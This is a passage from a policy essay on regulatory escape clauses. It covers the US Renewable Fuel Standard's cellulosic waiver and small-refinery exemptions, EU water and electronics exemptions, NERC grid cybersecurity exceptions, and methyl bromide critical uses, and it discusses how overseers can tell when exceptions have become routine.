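The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026) lists the requirements, and the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *RFS2 Mandates and Net RINs Generated for Cellulosic Biofuels* lists production for 2013 to 2024. The D.C. Circuit's *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013) reports zero production in 2010 and 2011, and *DC Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on Biofuels Targets* (2013) puts the 2012 figure at about 22,000 gallons. The 2025 figure is the quantity that EPA found available when it cut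 that year's requirement.

From 2010 to 2022 the statute required almost 72 billion gallons of cellulosic biofuel, and producers made about 3.1 billion, or 4%. According to EPA, more than 95% of the fuel companies have used to meet the cellulosic requirement has been compressed or liquefied natural gas made from biogas, which landfills and similar sources give off, rather than liquid fuel made from switchgrass.

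A requirement lowered to match forecast production cannot push producers to make more fuel than they were likely to make anyway. It guarantees a market for any company that succeeds, but nobody pays a penalty if the whole industry fails. The mandate therefore encourages innovation mainly through the price of compliance credits (RINs).

When EPA cuts the cellulosic requirement, it may also cut the two wider categories by up to the same amount. If it doesn't, other biofuels must fill the gap, much as a company exempt under section 55.7 must meet a substitute requirement. EPA did not cut the wider categories in 2012 because it expected imported sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel to make up the missing 490 million gallons. In 2022 the gap was more than 15 billion gallons, far more than other fuels could fill, so EPA cut the wider categories too. In 2024 companies had already produced 10.4 billion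 advanced RINs against a requirement of 6.5 billion, and EPA saw no reason for a cut.

### Why the forecast has to be neutral

At first EPA tried to use its forecast to encourage the industry. For 2012, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, projected 6.9 million gallons, while EPA projected 8.65 million, or 10.45 million ethanol-equivalent gallons. Both agencies looked at the same plants, but EIA assumed that a new commercial plant would run at 25% of capacity in its first year, whereas EPA relied on the owners' expected start-up dates. EPA also wrote that it was balancing the uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry".

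EPA had already projected 5 million gallons for 2010 and 6.6 million for 2011, but producers made none in either year. (The Congressional Research Service lists the 2011 requirement as 6.0 million.) The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, sued. In January 2013 the D.C. Circuit ruled that EPA "did not take neutral aim at accuracy". Judge Stephen Williams wrote that a "projected volume" is a prediction of what will happen. The waiver is a "safety valve" for refiners, who would otherwise have to buy more fuel than existed or pay fines. EPA pointed out that refiners could carry a deficit into the next year. Williams replied that a refiner that carried a deficit over from 2010 would have found no fuel in 2011 either.

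EPA also relied on earlier cases in which the court had let agencies base standards on future technology. Williams answered that in those cases the government had put pressure on an industry with the expertise to solve the problem. Here, he wrote, EPA was telling the producers, "If you fail, we'll fine your customers," and those customers, the refiners, could do nothing except buy the fuel.

EPA's concern was still reasonable. If it sets the requirement too low and producers make more fuel than expected, there will be more cellulosic RINs than refiners need. The surplus will be worth no more than ordinary advanced RINs, so producers will lose money because they made more fuel. But once refiners are competing for every gallon, raising the requirement does not increase producers' sales. It can raise the price of RINs, but only up to the price of the substitute that EPA sells. In 2012 that substitute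 cost 78 cents, so the inflated requirement could have cost refiners about $8 million even though almost none of the fuel was produced.

The court rejected some of the industry's arguments. It held that EPA could depart from EIA's estimate and could use the producers' own predictions if it treated them with caution. But EPA could not plan for its overestimates to outweigh its underestimates. A neutral forecast in this sense is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood.

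Suppose that the country has one plant, with a 50% chance of producing nothing next year, a 30% chance of producing 4 million gallons, and a 20% chance of producing 10 million. The weighted average is 3.2 million:

(0.3 × 4) + (0.2 × 10) = 3.2

If EPA requires 3.2 million gallons, the expected overestimate is 1.6 million (0.5 × 3.2). The expected underestimate is also 1.6 million (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 6.8), so the forecast is neutral. If EPA instead requires 8 million to encourage the owner, the expected overestimate rises to 5.2 million and the expected underestimate falls to 0.4 million.

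Even with the neutral forecast, there is a 50% chance that refiners will have to buy 3.2 million gallons that do not exist. A neutral forecast makes the relief the right size on average, but refiners still need some other protection in years when the forecast is too high.

The ruling ended the 2012 requirement. EPA rescinded the 2011 requirement, and it agreed to reconsider the 2013 one after two oil industry groups petitioned it. From 2016 to 2019 EPA set each requirement before the year began. Production fell short by 17% in 2016 and 19% in 2017, exceeded the requirement by 9% in 2018, and fell short by 1% in 2019. Over the four years producers made 6% less than EPA had required, a much smaller shortfall than in 2010 and 2011.

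### Relief after the year is over

Under the statute, EPA must make its forecast and cut the requirement by November 30 of the year before, but it has often acted much later. It cut the 2013 requirement in May 2014, the 2020 and 2021 requirements in July 2022, and the 2024 requirement in June 2025. It announced the 2025 cut, from 1.38 billion RINs to 1.21 billion, in March 2026.

By then EPA can count the RINs, so the relief is almost exactly the right size. Some commenters argued that a "projected" volume has to be a prediction. EPA replied that the courts had let it issue other biofuel standards late, and that nobody had specifically challenged its late use of this waiver. But late relief does not guide decisions. EPA conceded in 2022 that a rule for a year already over could not encourage more fuel production in that year.

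Regulators can refuse relief entirely, as EPA did after the 2023 shortfall. EPA had required 840 million RINs, and producers made about 775 million. The American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), the refiners' trade association, petitioned for a general waiver, and EPA (2024) refused. EPA calculated that refiners would need 850 million RINs, since the actual obligation depends on how much gasoline and diesel they produce. According to AFPM (2024), they could use the 775 million from 2023 and about 75 million left over from 2022. That supply roughly equaled the need, so meeting the obligation in full depended on every spare RIN reaching a refiner that needed it. EPA added that refiners could carry deficits into 2024.

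Some did, and 2024 was another short year. When EPA finally cut the 2024 requirement, it acknowledged that it had not used the cellulosic waiver for 2023. It said it had considered only the general waiver when deciding AFPM's petition. That explains the refusal, but it is hard to see why a mandatory waiver should depend on which waiver a trade association asked for.

Refiners also had reason to doubt that the waiver still existed. The statute bases the forecast on an estimate from EIA, but EIA's duty to supply one ended in 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2022) predicted that the waivers would no longer matter from 2023, when EPA began to set the quantities. EPA later concluded that the waiver survived, because the statute applies it to "any calendar year". A drafter can avoid this dispute by checking that every report or estimate the trigger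 depends on will last as long as the clause.

### What a waiver credit costs

Whenever EPA uses the cellulosic waiver, it must also sell "waiver credits", which refiners can use in place of cellulosic RINs. The statute sets the price at either 25 cents or $3.00 minus the average wholesale price of a gallon of gasoline, whichever is higher. The 25 cents and the $3.00 rise with inflation.

EPA's *Cellulosic Waiver Credit Price Calculation for 2025* (2026) sets out the latest calculation. Consumer prices rose by a factor of 1.488 between January 2009 and June 2024, which turns $3.00 into $4.46 and 25 cents into 37 cents. For gasoline, EPA used average prices from July 2023 to June 2024 in New York Harbor ($2.52), on the Gulf Coast ($2.42) and in Los Angeles ($2.80). It gave the first two a weight of 37.5% each and Los Angeles 25%, for an average of $2.56. The price of a waiver credit is therefore:

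$4.46 − $2.56 = $1.91 (the figures are rounded)

This is more than 37 cents, so it is the price for 2025.

The formula makes waiver credits cheap when gasoline is expensive, which is when biofuel needs the least help to compete. If gasoline had averaged more than about $4.09, the 37-cent minimum would have applied. Since 2010 the credit price has ranged from $0.42 in 2013 to $2.31 in 2022, according to EPA's *Cellulosic Waiver Credits under the Renewable Fuel Standard Program*.

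Only refiners and importers with a cellulosic obligation can buy waiver credits. They buy them when they file their annual reports, and they cannot buy more than they need after counting the cellulosic RINs they own (eCFR). They cannot sell the credits or save them for another year. These limits prevent companies from stockpiling cheap waiver credits, which would reduce demand for cellulosic fuel later.

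A waiver credit covers only the cellulosic requirement, while a cellulosic RIN also counts toward the advanced biofuel and total renewable fuel requirements. To replace a cellulosic RIN fully, a refiner has to buy both a waiver credit and an advanced RIN. In 2024 the credit cost $1.61 and the advanced RIN $0.78, or $2.39 in all.

But cellulosic RINs sold for an average of $3.11 during 2024. The waiver credits did not hold the price down to $2.39, because nobody could be sure that EPA would offer any. EPA did not publish its proposal until December 2024, and the proposal relied on the general waiver, which does not come with waiver credits. A refiner that bought 5.9 million RINs at the average price paid about $4.2 million more than one that waited for the waiver credits. The comparison is rough, because the average includes RINs from 2023 that some refiners needed for that year. But it shows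 how late relief can penalize companies that comply early, a concern the court raised about Ford in 1973.

### Paying instead of proving

When relief has a price, a company can choose between complying and paying. A refiner compares the price of a cellulosic RIN with the $2.39 it would cost to replace one, and takes the cheaper option. The refiner does not have to disclose its costs or show that it tried to comply, and EPA does not have to hold a hearing or judge the company's good faith, as EPA did with Chrysler.

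Refiners under the biofuel mandate have this choice only after a waiver, but many state renewable-power laws offer it every year. An electricity supplier must hold certificates showing that a set share of its power came from renewable sources. If it holds too few, it makes an "alternative compliance payment" for each missing megawatt-hour, without having to show that renewable power was unavailable. If the payment is $50, the supplier will buy certificates when they cost $35 and pay the state when they cost $60.

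Economists who favor price caps argue that legislatures set quantities without knowing what they will cost. Suppose a law requires 100 million gallons of a new fuel, and each gallon does $2 worth of good by reducing pollution. If the fuel costs $1 a gallon more than gasoline, companies spend an extra $100 million to produce $200 million in benefits. If it costs $6 more, they spend an extra $600 million for the same benefits. With a cap of $2 a gallon, companies make the fuel in the first case and pay the government $200 million instead in the second, which it can spend on something more useful. The legislature gets the fuel whenever the benefits exceed the extra cost, without needing to know that cost in advance.

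A cap also eases the hold-up problem that Gersbach and Glazer described. A government is more likely to collect $2 a gallon than to shut down refineries, so companies have more reason to take the mandate seriously.

The main objection to a cap is that it gives up the guaranteed result. If a factory could pay a fee instead of reducing lead in the air, its workers would still breathe the lead. A cap works well when each extra unit makes the harm only slightly worse, but poorly for a safety limit.

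A cap can also prevent the innovation that a technology-forcing law is meant to bring about. The first plant to use a new process is usually expensive, and later ones cost less because engineers have learned from it. Suppose the first plant needs $3.50 a gallon on top of the price of gasoline and the tenth would need $1.20. If the cap limits the first plant to $2.39, nobody builds it, so nobody builds the tenth either. Supporters of caps can reply that the government should raise the cap to allow for what engineers learn, or pay for early plants directly. Either would work in principle, but the government would then need to know future costs, which the cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

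The cellulosic mandate does not settle the argument. Production grew from nothing to more than a billion RINs a year, with waiver credits on sale almost every year, but nearly all of the growth came from biogas. A higher credit price might have paid for plants that turn switchgrass into ethanol, or it might only have raised the profits of companies that already sold biogas.

Waiver credits also differ from the payment in the earlier example, where a company deciding whether to do research would pay for its own failure. Refiners instead pay EPA for the failure of the fuel producers. The producers benefit only because refiners will pay more for a RIN when the waiver credit is expensive, so the price of the credit limits the producers' reward for success.

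EPA protects refiners better by both cutting the requirement and selling waiver credits than by doing only one. If it had left the 2022 requirement at 16 billion gallons and only sold waiver credits, refiners would have had to spend $35 billion on about 15.3 billion credits, which would in effect have been a fuel tax. If it cut requirements without selling credits, some refiners would be unable to comply in years like 2017, when production fell 59 million gallons short of the forecast. At $2.00 each, credits for that whole shortfall would have cost $118 million.

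### When repeated waivers change the target

Congress also limited how long the relief could last. The general waiver ends after one year unless EPA renews it. A separate waiver for biodiesel and similar fuels applies when prices rise sharply. It lasts 60 days, with a possible 60 more, and can cut the requirement by no more than 15%. EPA had never used it as of July 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. The cellulosic waiver covers one year at a time, but EPA has to use it whenever production falls short, so it can apply every year.

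A "reset" rule was meant to deal with that. If EPA waived at least 20% of a requirement for two consecutive years, or at least 50% in a single year, it had to rewrite the statutory quantities for later years, starting with 2016. EPA had to consider several factors, including biofuel's effects on the environment, energy security, fuel prices and jobs. The rule did not specify the new quantities.

The cellulosic requirement met this condition immediately, when EPA cut it by more than 93% in 2010. The advanced requirement met it through cuts of 29% in 2014 and 48% in 2015, and the total requirement through cuts of 26% in 2018 and 29% in 2019. In 2017 EPA had cut the total by 19.7%, just below the threshold. A fixed threshold gives an agency a reason to stop just short of it, though nothing suggests that EPA aimed for that figure.

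EPA did not use the reset until July 2022, when it rewrote the quantities for 2020, 2021 and 2022, the last three years in the statute. For 2020 and 2021, which were already over, it set the requirements at the amounts companies had used. One of its reasons, the sharp drop in fuel demand during the pandemic in 2020, had little to do with repeated waivers.

For cellulosic biofuel, the reset changed almost nothing. From 2016 to 2019, EPA left the statutory quantities unchanged and waived about 95% of them each year. When it finally rewrote them, it noted that the waiver alone would have justified the same cellulosic figures. The reset mattered more for the wider categories, where EPA could choose whether to grant relief. A drafter who includes a reset rule should also specify what happens if the agency ignores it. For example, the statutory quantity could automatically fall to the average of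 the last three years' production.

The reset does not apply to the quantities that EPA has set since 2023. Congress told EPA to set these on the assumption that it would not need to waive them. Production then fell short by 8% in 2023, 7% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. None of these shortfalls would have triggered the old rule, but three in a row suggest that EPA's forecasts are still too high. For 2026 EPA required 1.36 billion RINs, slightly less than its original figure for 2025, and for 2027 it required 1.43 billion (EPA's *Final Renewable Fuel Standards for 2026 and 2027* (2026)). EPA now expects the number of vehicles that run on natural gas to limit production. It can legitimately consider this because biogas does not qualify as cellulosic biofuel until a vehicle uses it, although the D.C. Circuit did not let EPA count a lack of suitable cars under the general waiver.

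### Exemptions for small refineries

Small refineries can also ask EPA to release them from the whole biofuel mandate if it would cause them "disproportionate economic hardship". The test concerns one plant's finances, so a refinery can qualify even when biofuel is plentiful. It is easier to meet than the industry-wide test in workplace-safety law.

EPA had a backlog of petitions for exemptions going back to 2016. In August 2025 it decided 175 of them, granting 64 full exemptions and 76 exemptions from half the obligation. In November it decided 16 more, granting 2 full exemptions and 12 half exemptions. Altogether, 154 of the 191 petitions received at least partial relief.

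The timing of exemptions determines who bears their cost. Suppose refiners must supply 10 billion RINs in total and produce 100 billion gallons of gasoline and diesel, so each must cover 10% of its production. If EPA knows in advance that it will exempt refineries producing 5 billion gallons, it can raise the percentage for the rest to about 10.5%, and the total stays at 10 billion RINs. If it grants the exemptions after the year is over, the exempt refineries have half a billion RINs they no longer need. Refiners can use these the next year in place of new biofuel, so demand for biofuel falls.

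When EPA set the requirements for 2023 to 2025, it expected to grant few or no exemptions. Its decisions in 2025 freed 1.9 billion RINs from 2023 and 2024, and it expected exemptions for 2025 to free another 990 million. In its 2026 rule, EPA added 70% of that combined total to the requirements for other refiners, 0.99 billion RINs in 2026 and 1.04 billion in 2027. This increased the total renewable fuel requirement by about 4% each year. EPA added nothing to the cellulosic requirement.

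Biofuel producers argued that EPA had the power and the duty to shift all the exempted volume. Otherwise, they said, refiners would use the old RINs and producers would lose sales in 2026 and 2027. Refiners answered that EPA had no legal authority to shift any of it. They said a shift would make a refiner without an exemption cover part of its competitors' obligations from years in which it had already met its own.

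EPA chose 70% to protect most of the demand for biofuel while leaving refiners some RINs in reserve. The shifted volume was already more than half of the spare RINs. With a smaller reserve, bad weather or an unexpected rise in fuel demand would be more likely to leave some refiners unable to comply. These arguments support a figure below 100%, but they do not show that 70% is better than 60% or 80%.

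The shift also reverses the usual arrangement, in which a company that gets relief has to offset its extra emissions, as under section 55.7. Here other refiners make up the difference, and they may have to buy the spare RINs from the exempt refineries. EPA does not expect this to hurt refiners, because its fuel market analysis found that, on average nationally, they recover the cost of RINs by charging more for gasoline and diesel. If so, drivers pay for most of the shift. But the same finding weakens the case for the exemptions, since buying RINs is not a hardship for a small refinery that can pass on the cost. An exemption makes sense only for a refinery that can show why it cannot do so, for example because of conditions in its local market.

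After the D.C. Circuit struck down EPA's 500 million gallon cut in the 2016 requirement, EPA eventually restored the volume by adding 250 million gallons to the requirements for each of 2022 and 2023. Refiners that had opened or expanded since 2016 therefore had to help make up a shortfall from before then. A clause that promises to recover lost volumes should set a deadline early enough that the same companies are still in the market.

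AFPM challenged the 2026 rule in the D.C. Circuit at the end of May (AFPM's *Petition for Review* (2026)). In the same month the House of Representatives passed a bill that would replace most of the current system from 2028. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would have EPA cut every small refining company's obligation by 75% and stop granting exemptions for disproportionate hardship. A refinery could still petition for an exemption if it faced imminent closure, but its evidence would be public. The bill would also ban EPA from shifting exempted volumes onto other refiners. A Senate draft with some similar provisions would allow such shifts, but it did not leave committee in August.

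A fixed discount would let EPA know the size of the relief before the year begins and spare small refineries years of waiting for a decision, but it would also go to companies that can easily afford to comply. The House bill limits this problem by counting production at all of a parent company's plants when deciding whether the company is small.

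## Checking whether exceptions have become routine

EPA fully or partly granted about 81% of the small-refinery petitions it decided in 2025. Exemptions may have become routine, but the high rate could also mean that mostly strong candidates applied, since a refinery with little chance of success has little reason to pay lawyers for a petition. To tell how routine they are, an overseer would need to know how many refineries were eligible to apply, how many of those granted exemptions had also received them the year before, and whether any later went back to meeting the mandate in full.

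Drift is the change of an escape clause from rare use to routine use. An overseer can look for it in four figures:

- The share excused is the number of parties with relief divided by the number that could have received it. It can also be a share of years, and by that measure EPA has excused refiners from part of the cellulosic requirement in 15 years out of 16.
- The renewal rate is the share of expiring exceptions that continue.
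- The length of stay is how long a typical exception lasts. When the total is steady, dividing the number in force by the number that end each year gives a rough average.
- The last figure is how many exceptions ended because someone rewrote the target, as opposed to how many ended because the party complied.

The share of plants excused does not by itself show whether the same plants are excused every year. Suppose a law binds 100 plants and 20 of them have relief in any given year. In one program, each plant complies after one year of relief, and a different 20 plants need relief the next year. In another, the same 20 plants hold relief for ten years. The renewal rate is zero in the first program and 100% in the second, and the average stay is one year in the first and at least ten in the second. The first program probably needs a longer lead time. In the second, the requirement may never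 have suited the 20 plants, or they may have learned that nobody will refuse them.

An overseer should count the parties excused, and if possible the pollution or equipment covered, rather than the number of decisions. One decision can excuse dozens of plants, as some of the 2025 exemptions from US air-toxics limits did.

### European rivers and lakes

The European Union's Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, required member states to bring their rivers, lakes, coastal waters and groundwater to "good status" within 15 years. For surface water this means good ecological status and good chemical status. Ecological status covers plants, fish and the shape of the river, and chemical status depends on concentrations of listed pollutants. Countries report on "water bodies", such as a stretch of river or a lake, in plans they revise every six years.

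The European Commission's *Guidance for the implementation of the Water Framework Directive* (2026) explains the main escape clauses, which are in Article 4. Under Article 4(4), a country can postpone the deadline for a water body if finishing the work in time is technically infeasible or disproportionately expensive, or if nature needs longer to recover. Article 4(5) lets it set a lower objective if good status is infeasible or disproportionately expensive, provided it has taken every feasible and affordable measure. Article 4(7) allows new projects that damage a water body, such as dams, only if they serve an overriding public interest and no better alternative is feasible at a reasonable cost.

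The country that owes the duty also decides whether it qualifies for relief, subject to the Commission and the courts. Unlike an offshore operator under section 55.7, it does not have to persuade an outside authority first.

By 2019, four years after the original deadline, more than half of Europe's water bodies were under exemptions, according to an official evaluation cited in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/805* (2026). According to the same preamble, 40% of surface water bodies were in good or high ecological status in 2021 and 38% were in good chemical status. A surface water body needs both to have good status, so at least 62% were not known to have reached it, and each of those was either exempt or in breach.

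The exempt share is harder to compare from one plan to the next, because both the water bodies and the list of pollutants can change. Countries draw the boundaries of their own water bodies, and the Commission acknowledges that size can affect the result. If a country reports a 100-kilometer river with one polluted 20-kilometer stretch as a single water body, all of it may fail. If the country divides the river into five equal water bodies, one of which is the polluted stretch, 20% fail. Before 2026 the EU had set limits for 53 substances or groups, and a surface water body fails if it exceeds any one of them. If a river had a 99% chance of meeting each limit independently, it would meet all 53 about 59% of the time. With 20 more limits, the figure would drop to 48% even if the water were no dirtier.

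### What happens to the water exemptions after 2027

The directive has a backstop date, after which the requirement applies even if the reason for delay remains. Countries can postpone the original standards on grounds of technical feasibility or cost only until the end of 2027. This limit is less strict than it looks, for several reasons.

Extensions for natural conditions can run past 2027 if the country has already taken all the measures needed and is waiting for the water to recover. Countries can postpone limits that the EU introduced in 2013 until 2039, and limits it introduced in 2026 until 2045. For nickel, they can postpone the 2008 limit until the end of 2027 and the stricter 2026 limit, which applies from December 2033, until December 2039. When a regulator tightens a standard for good scientific reasons, it therefore also gives countries a new period in which they can delay compliance.

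A country can also move a water body from one exemption to another. Article 4(5), which allows lower objectives, has no final date, although countries must review each lower objective in every new plan. The Commission's guidance suggests using it for old mercury pollution that nobody can clean up, and for long-established mines that already use the best available controls. This is reasonable for mercury, but it means that extensions could fall sharply after 2027 while lower objectives rise, so an overseer should track both.

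Some relief does not appear in the count. Around a discharge pipe, authorities may designate a "mixing zone" where pollution can exceed the limit, as long as the rest of the water body complies. The guidance encourages authorities to consider this for new mines and notes that they can subtract natural background levels of metals before comparing a measurement with the limit. Both adjustments can be justified, but either can mean that a case that would otherwise need an exemption is recorded as compliant.

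In 2026 the EU added two more grounds for an exception. Article 4(7a) allows a project to harm a water body temporarily if the effect is undetectable after one year, or after three years for plants and animals. The harm cannot come from a direct discharge of pollutants, and the authority must check afterwards that the harm has gone. Article 4(7b) allows moving polluted water or sediment into a surface water body if this adds no pollution overall. Neither ground requires an overriding public interest.

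The Commission expects the changes to help mines in particular, but its examples also include bridges, port dredging, and housing on land where builders have to pump out contaminated groundwater. The older project exemption did not cover some of this work. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, objects in *EU Council adopts improved water quality standards* that the changes weaken the rule against letting water get worse. The short-term exemption has a clear limit and a check, so it should be fairly easy to police. The design of the relocation exemption is more troubling because the receiving water must already be failing for most of the pollutants that arrive, which makes more relief available where a water body has missed its target.

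The target itself may also change. In December 2025 the Commission announced that it would "review and revise" the directive in the second quarter of 2026, with attention to simplification and bottlenecks, according to EEB's *Water Framework Directive review and revision* (2026).

Whether this reflects drift or an unrealistic target depends on the pollutant. Mercury left over from decades of burning coal will stay in European rivers whatever a government does now. Governments could reduce fertilizer and pesticide runoff, but they have often chosen not to pay for the reductions. The 2019 evaluation attributed slow progress partly to a lack of money and to farming and other policies that took too little account of water. Exemption figures for each pollutant would separate these cases. The 2026 directive moves toward this by planning common indicators that show progress on each element, even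 where the water body as a whole still fails.

### Hazardous substances in electronics

Since July 2006, EU rules known as RoHS have limited lead, mercury, cadmium and several other hazardous substances to small concentrations in most electrical products. The current version, Directive 2011/65/EU, lets the Commission exempt a use if replacing the substance is "scientifically or technically impracticable", if substitutes are unreliable, or if they would probably do more harm overall than the substance they replace.

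An exemption covers a use, such as copper alloys with up to 4% lead, and any manufacturer can rely on it without applying. This saves much paperwork, but an overseer can only count the listed exemptions, and cannot see how many products depend on each one or how much lead those products contain.

Each exemption lasts for up to five years for most products and up to seven for medical devices and measuring instruments. Companies must apply for renewal at least 18 months before the end date, and the exemption stays valid until the Commission decides. If the Commission refuses, the exemption continues for another 12 to 18 months so that manufacturers can adjust.

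Suppose the Commission takes four years longer than it should and then refuses. The five-year exemption will have lasted for as long as ten and a half years:

5 + 4 + 1.5 = 10.5

The company gets most of this extra time even if its application was weak. Something similar happened with fluorescent lamps. Their mercury exemptions were due to end in July 2016, but manufacturers had applied for renewal, and the Commission did not end the main ones until 2023, when LED lamps had long been on sale. The exemptions for lead in steel, aluminum and copper alloys date from the original 2003 directive. They were due to expire in July 2021, but the Commission did not decide on their renewal until late 2025.

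The rule protects manufacturers who apply on time, because a slow decision could otherwise make their products illegal overnight. A drafter could keep that protection and still limit the delay by letting an exemption run for no more than, say, two years past its end date while a renewal is pending. The Commission would then have to decide or explain publicly why it needed longer. Until such a limit exists, an overseer should count an exemption awaiting renewal as renewed, because the practical effect is the same.

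The Commission eventually applied the "impracticable" test to the lamp exemptions and ended them, since the test is hard to meet once a substitute is on sale everywhere. The exemptions for lead in alloys have lasted longer, but this does not prove that the Commission has been lenient, because lead makes metal easier to machine and substitutes do not suit every part.

### Cybersecurity on the power grid

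Of the four, the American power grid has the best records of exceptions, because its regulator required yearly counts from the start. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's cybersecurity standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In 2008 FERC accepted that some equipment, built to last for decades, could not meet the standards. It did not want companies to scrap this equipment early, so it created "technical feasibility exceptions".

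To get an exception, a company had to apply to one of NERC's regional bodies and show why a device could not comply. It also had to protect the device in another way that was about as secure, and plan for when it would no longer need the exception. Most current exceptions concern rules on passwords and failed log-ins, which a simple device such as a door controller may be unable to apply.

Early on, regional bodies accepted 1,124 requests in about a year, according to NERC's *TFE Annual Report* (2012). By September 2015 more than 4,300 exceptions were active. In the year to June 2015 the regional bodies approved 342 new requests and refused two, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC Submits Wide Area Analysis on Use of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2015).

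The number then fell sharply, mostly because NERC had rewritten the standards. More than 82% of the active exceptions were due to lapse in 2016 because the new version had no matching requirement that allowed them, which would have left fewer than 800. NERC's *2019 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2019) counted 426, and the total had fallen to 329 by 2023. The drop is therefore not evidence that companies had replaced their old equipment.

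The table shows the use of exceptions since then. It draws on the 2019 report and NERC's *2023 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2023) and *2024 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2024), and uses NERC's corrected figures where available. Only companies with computer systems that could have a medium or high impact on the grid can hold an exception.

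| Year to June | Companies with an exception | Companies that could hold one | Share | Devices covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 120 | 365 | 33% | 16,704 |
| 2019 | 123 | 372 | 33% | 19,801 |
| 2021 | 116 | 296 | 39% | 11,299 |
| 2022 | 95 | 274 | 35% | 10,859 |
| 2023 | 95 | 274 | 35% | 10,500 |
| 2024 | 94 | 270 | 35% | 11,051 |

Between 2019 and 2024, the share of eligible companies that held an exception stayed at a third or slightly more. The number holding one fell by almost a quarter, but so did the number eligible, partly, it seems, because companies merged or combined their registrations. NERC also publishes the share among all companies bound by any of the cybersecurity standards, 1,725 in 2024. That share is only 5%, but it understates how common exceptions are, because most of those companies have no systems that an exception could cover.

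The number of devices covered is a better measure of how much equipment falls short than the number of exceptions, and devices are spread very unevenly across exceptions. In Texas, three companies hold five exceptions that account for 84% of the devices covered there. Counting exceptions would give those five the same weight as five exceptions that each cover a single clock.

Exceptions also seem to last a long time. In the 2024 reporting year, regional bodies approved 31 new ones and the total stayed at 329, so about 31 must have ended. At that rate, the average exception would last more than ten years (329 ÷ 31 = 10.6). This is a rough estimate from a single year, but it fits the clause's purpose of letting long-lived equipment reach the end of its life.

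Refusals are weak evidence of whether anyone tests companies' claims that they cannot comply. Regional bodies refused seven requests in 2024. Three had the wrong number of devices, two turned out not to need an exception, one went to the wrong regional body, and one was refused by accident. In no case did the regional body find that the company could comply. That could mean that companies make only sound claims, since 294 of the 329 active exceptions rest on the ground that compliance is "not technically possible", which an engineer can check by looking at the device. It could also mean that nobody checks the claims carefully.

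NERC has had to correct its counts. It first reported that 77 companies held exceptions in 2018, then raised the figure to 120 a year later because the first count included only companies active in the program that year. In 2023 it counted 7,787 devices, then raised the figure to 10,500 because the software had left out devices whose paperwork was pending. An overseer relying on the first figures would have seen a decline that had not happened.

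### From approval to self-declaration

In 2019 NERC wrote that the burden of record-keeping for the exceptions process might outweigh any benefit to security. Companies complained that they needed a new approval just to add another door controller of a type already covered. So NERC proposed to replace the words "where technically feasible" with "per system capability". A company that could show its system was incapable of a required action would instead choose an equally effective alternative itself. Nobody would approve the decision, and regulators would normally learn of it only in an audit.

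FERC responded in March with Order No. 919, *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). FERC accepted the new wording and dropped the approval requirement, agreeing that the old process could delay security improvements. But it refused to rely on audits alone. NERC has to write clear criteria for when a company can use the exception, including a duty to put other protection in place. Companies must report and explain each use. NERC must then send FERC an annual report with the number of companies and exceptions, a comparison with the previous period, the requirements and types of equipment involved, and the kinds of alternative protection.

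NERC expected the number of exceptions to stay steady, and the grid operator MISO thought newer systems would need fewer. But the Edison Electric Institute, which represents large utilities, predicted that companies would "increasingly need" them as standards demanded features that some equipment lacks. FERC pointed out that the new wording also appears in six requirements that previously allowed no exceptions. The number could therefore rise just because more requirements allow them, and a fair comparison would separate those six from the rest.

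FERC's list omits how long exceptions have lasted and how many have ended, which would help show whether they are becoming routine. It also allows NERC to collect less detail on old exceptions, whose age matters most. The first annual report may come long after companies start using the new standards. It is due a year after the standards become compulsory, which should happen around the middle of 2028, but companies can adopt them from around the end of 2026, six months after the order took effect. NERC must have its criteria ready by then and could choose to publish the first counts well before 2029.

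NERC also argued that the new phrase "does not act like an exception", because companies still have to meet the security objective by other means. If so, there would be no exceptions to count, as with the "best available" standards in air pollution law. FERC gave up the approval requirement but required reports, so uses of the phrase can still be counted.

### Methyl bromide

Farmers once used methyl bromide gas to sterilize soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes, and food companies used it to kill pests in mills and warehouses. Because the gas damages the ozone layer, a treaty called the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, except for "critical uses" and a few other uses.

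The parties to the treaty set the test for a critical use in 1997, in Decision IX/6. A use qualifies only if losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption and the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative. Even then, the parties allow new production only if users have taken all feasible steps to reduce use and emissions, existing stocks cannot meet the need, and a research program is under way to find alternatives and get them approved. The research condition resembles the good-faith requirement for carmakers, but it applies every time a government requests an exemption.

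A government nominates each use and states how many tonnes it needs. A committee of technical experts reviews the nomination and can recommend a smaller amount. The parties then decide together, so a country needs the agreement of others that have already given up the gas and whose farmers may compete with its own. Each exemption normally covers one year.

The United States was the largest user. The parties allowed it about 9,550 tonnes for 2005, or 37% of what it had consumed in 1991. The amount dropped to about 3,230 tonnes for 2010 and 235 tonnes for 2016, after which the United States made no further requests. Its permitted use fell by more than 97% in eleven years, although the test did not change.

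At first, the "phase-out" left more than a third of the old consumption in place, which looked to many critics like a failure of the treaty. A review after two years would have found almost every large user still on the list. A high share of exempted use in the first years of a mandate is therefore weak evidence that exceptions have become routine.

The treaty also exempts methyl bromide that governments use for quarantine, to keep pests from crossing borders, and for treating goods shortly before shipment. This exemption has no yearly limit, and experts do not review each use. The world still uses roughly 10,000 tonnes a year under it, far more than for the remaining critical uses, so an overseer who looked only at the critical-use figures would miss most of the gas.

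### Which features go with shrinking use

| Program | Who decides | When relief ends | What the record counts | How use has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU water law | The country that owes the duty | 2027 for most extensions under the older standards; no final date for lower objectives | Water bodies | More than half exempt by 2019 |
| EU electronics limits | The Commission, at a manufacturer's request | After five or seven years, but not while a renewal is pending | Listed uses | Main lamp exemptions ended; lead in alloys still exempt after two decades |
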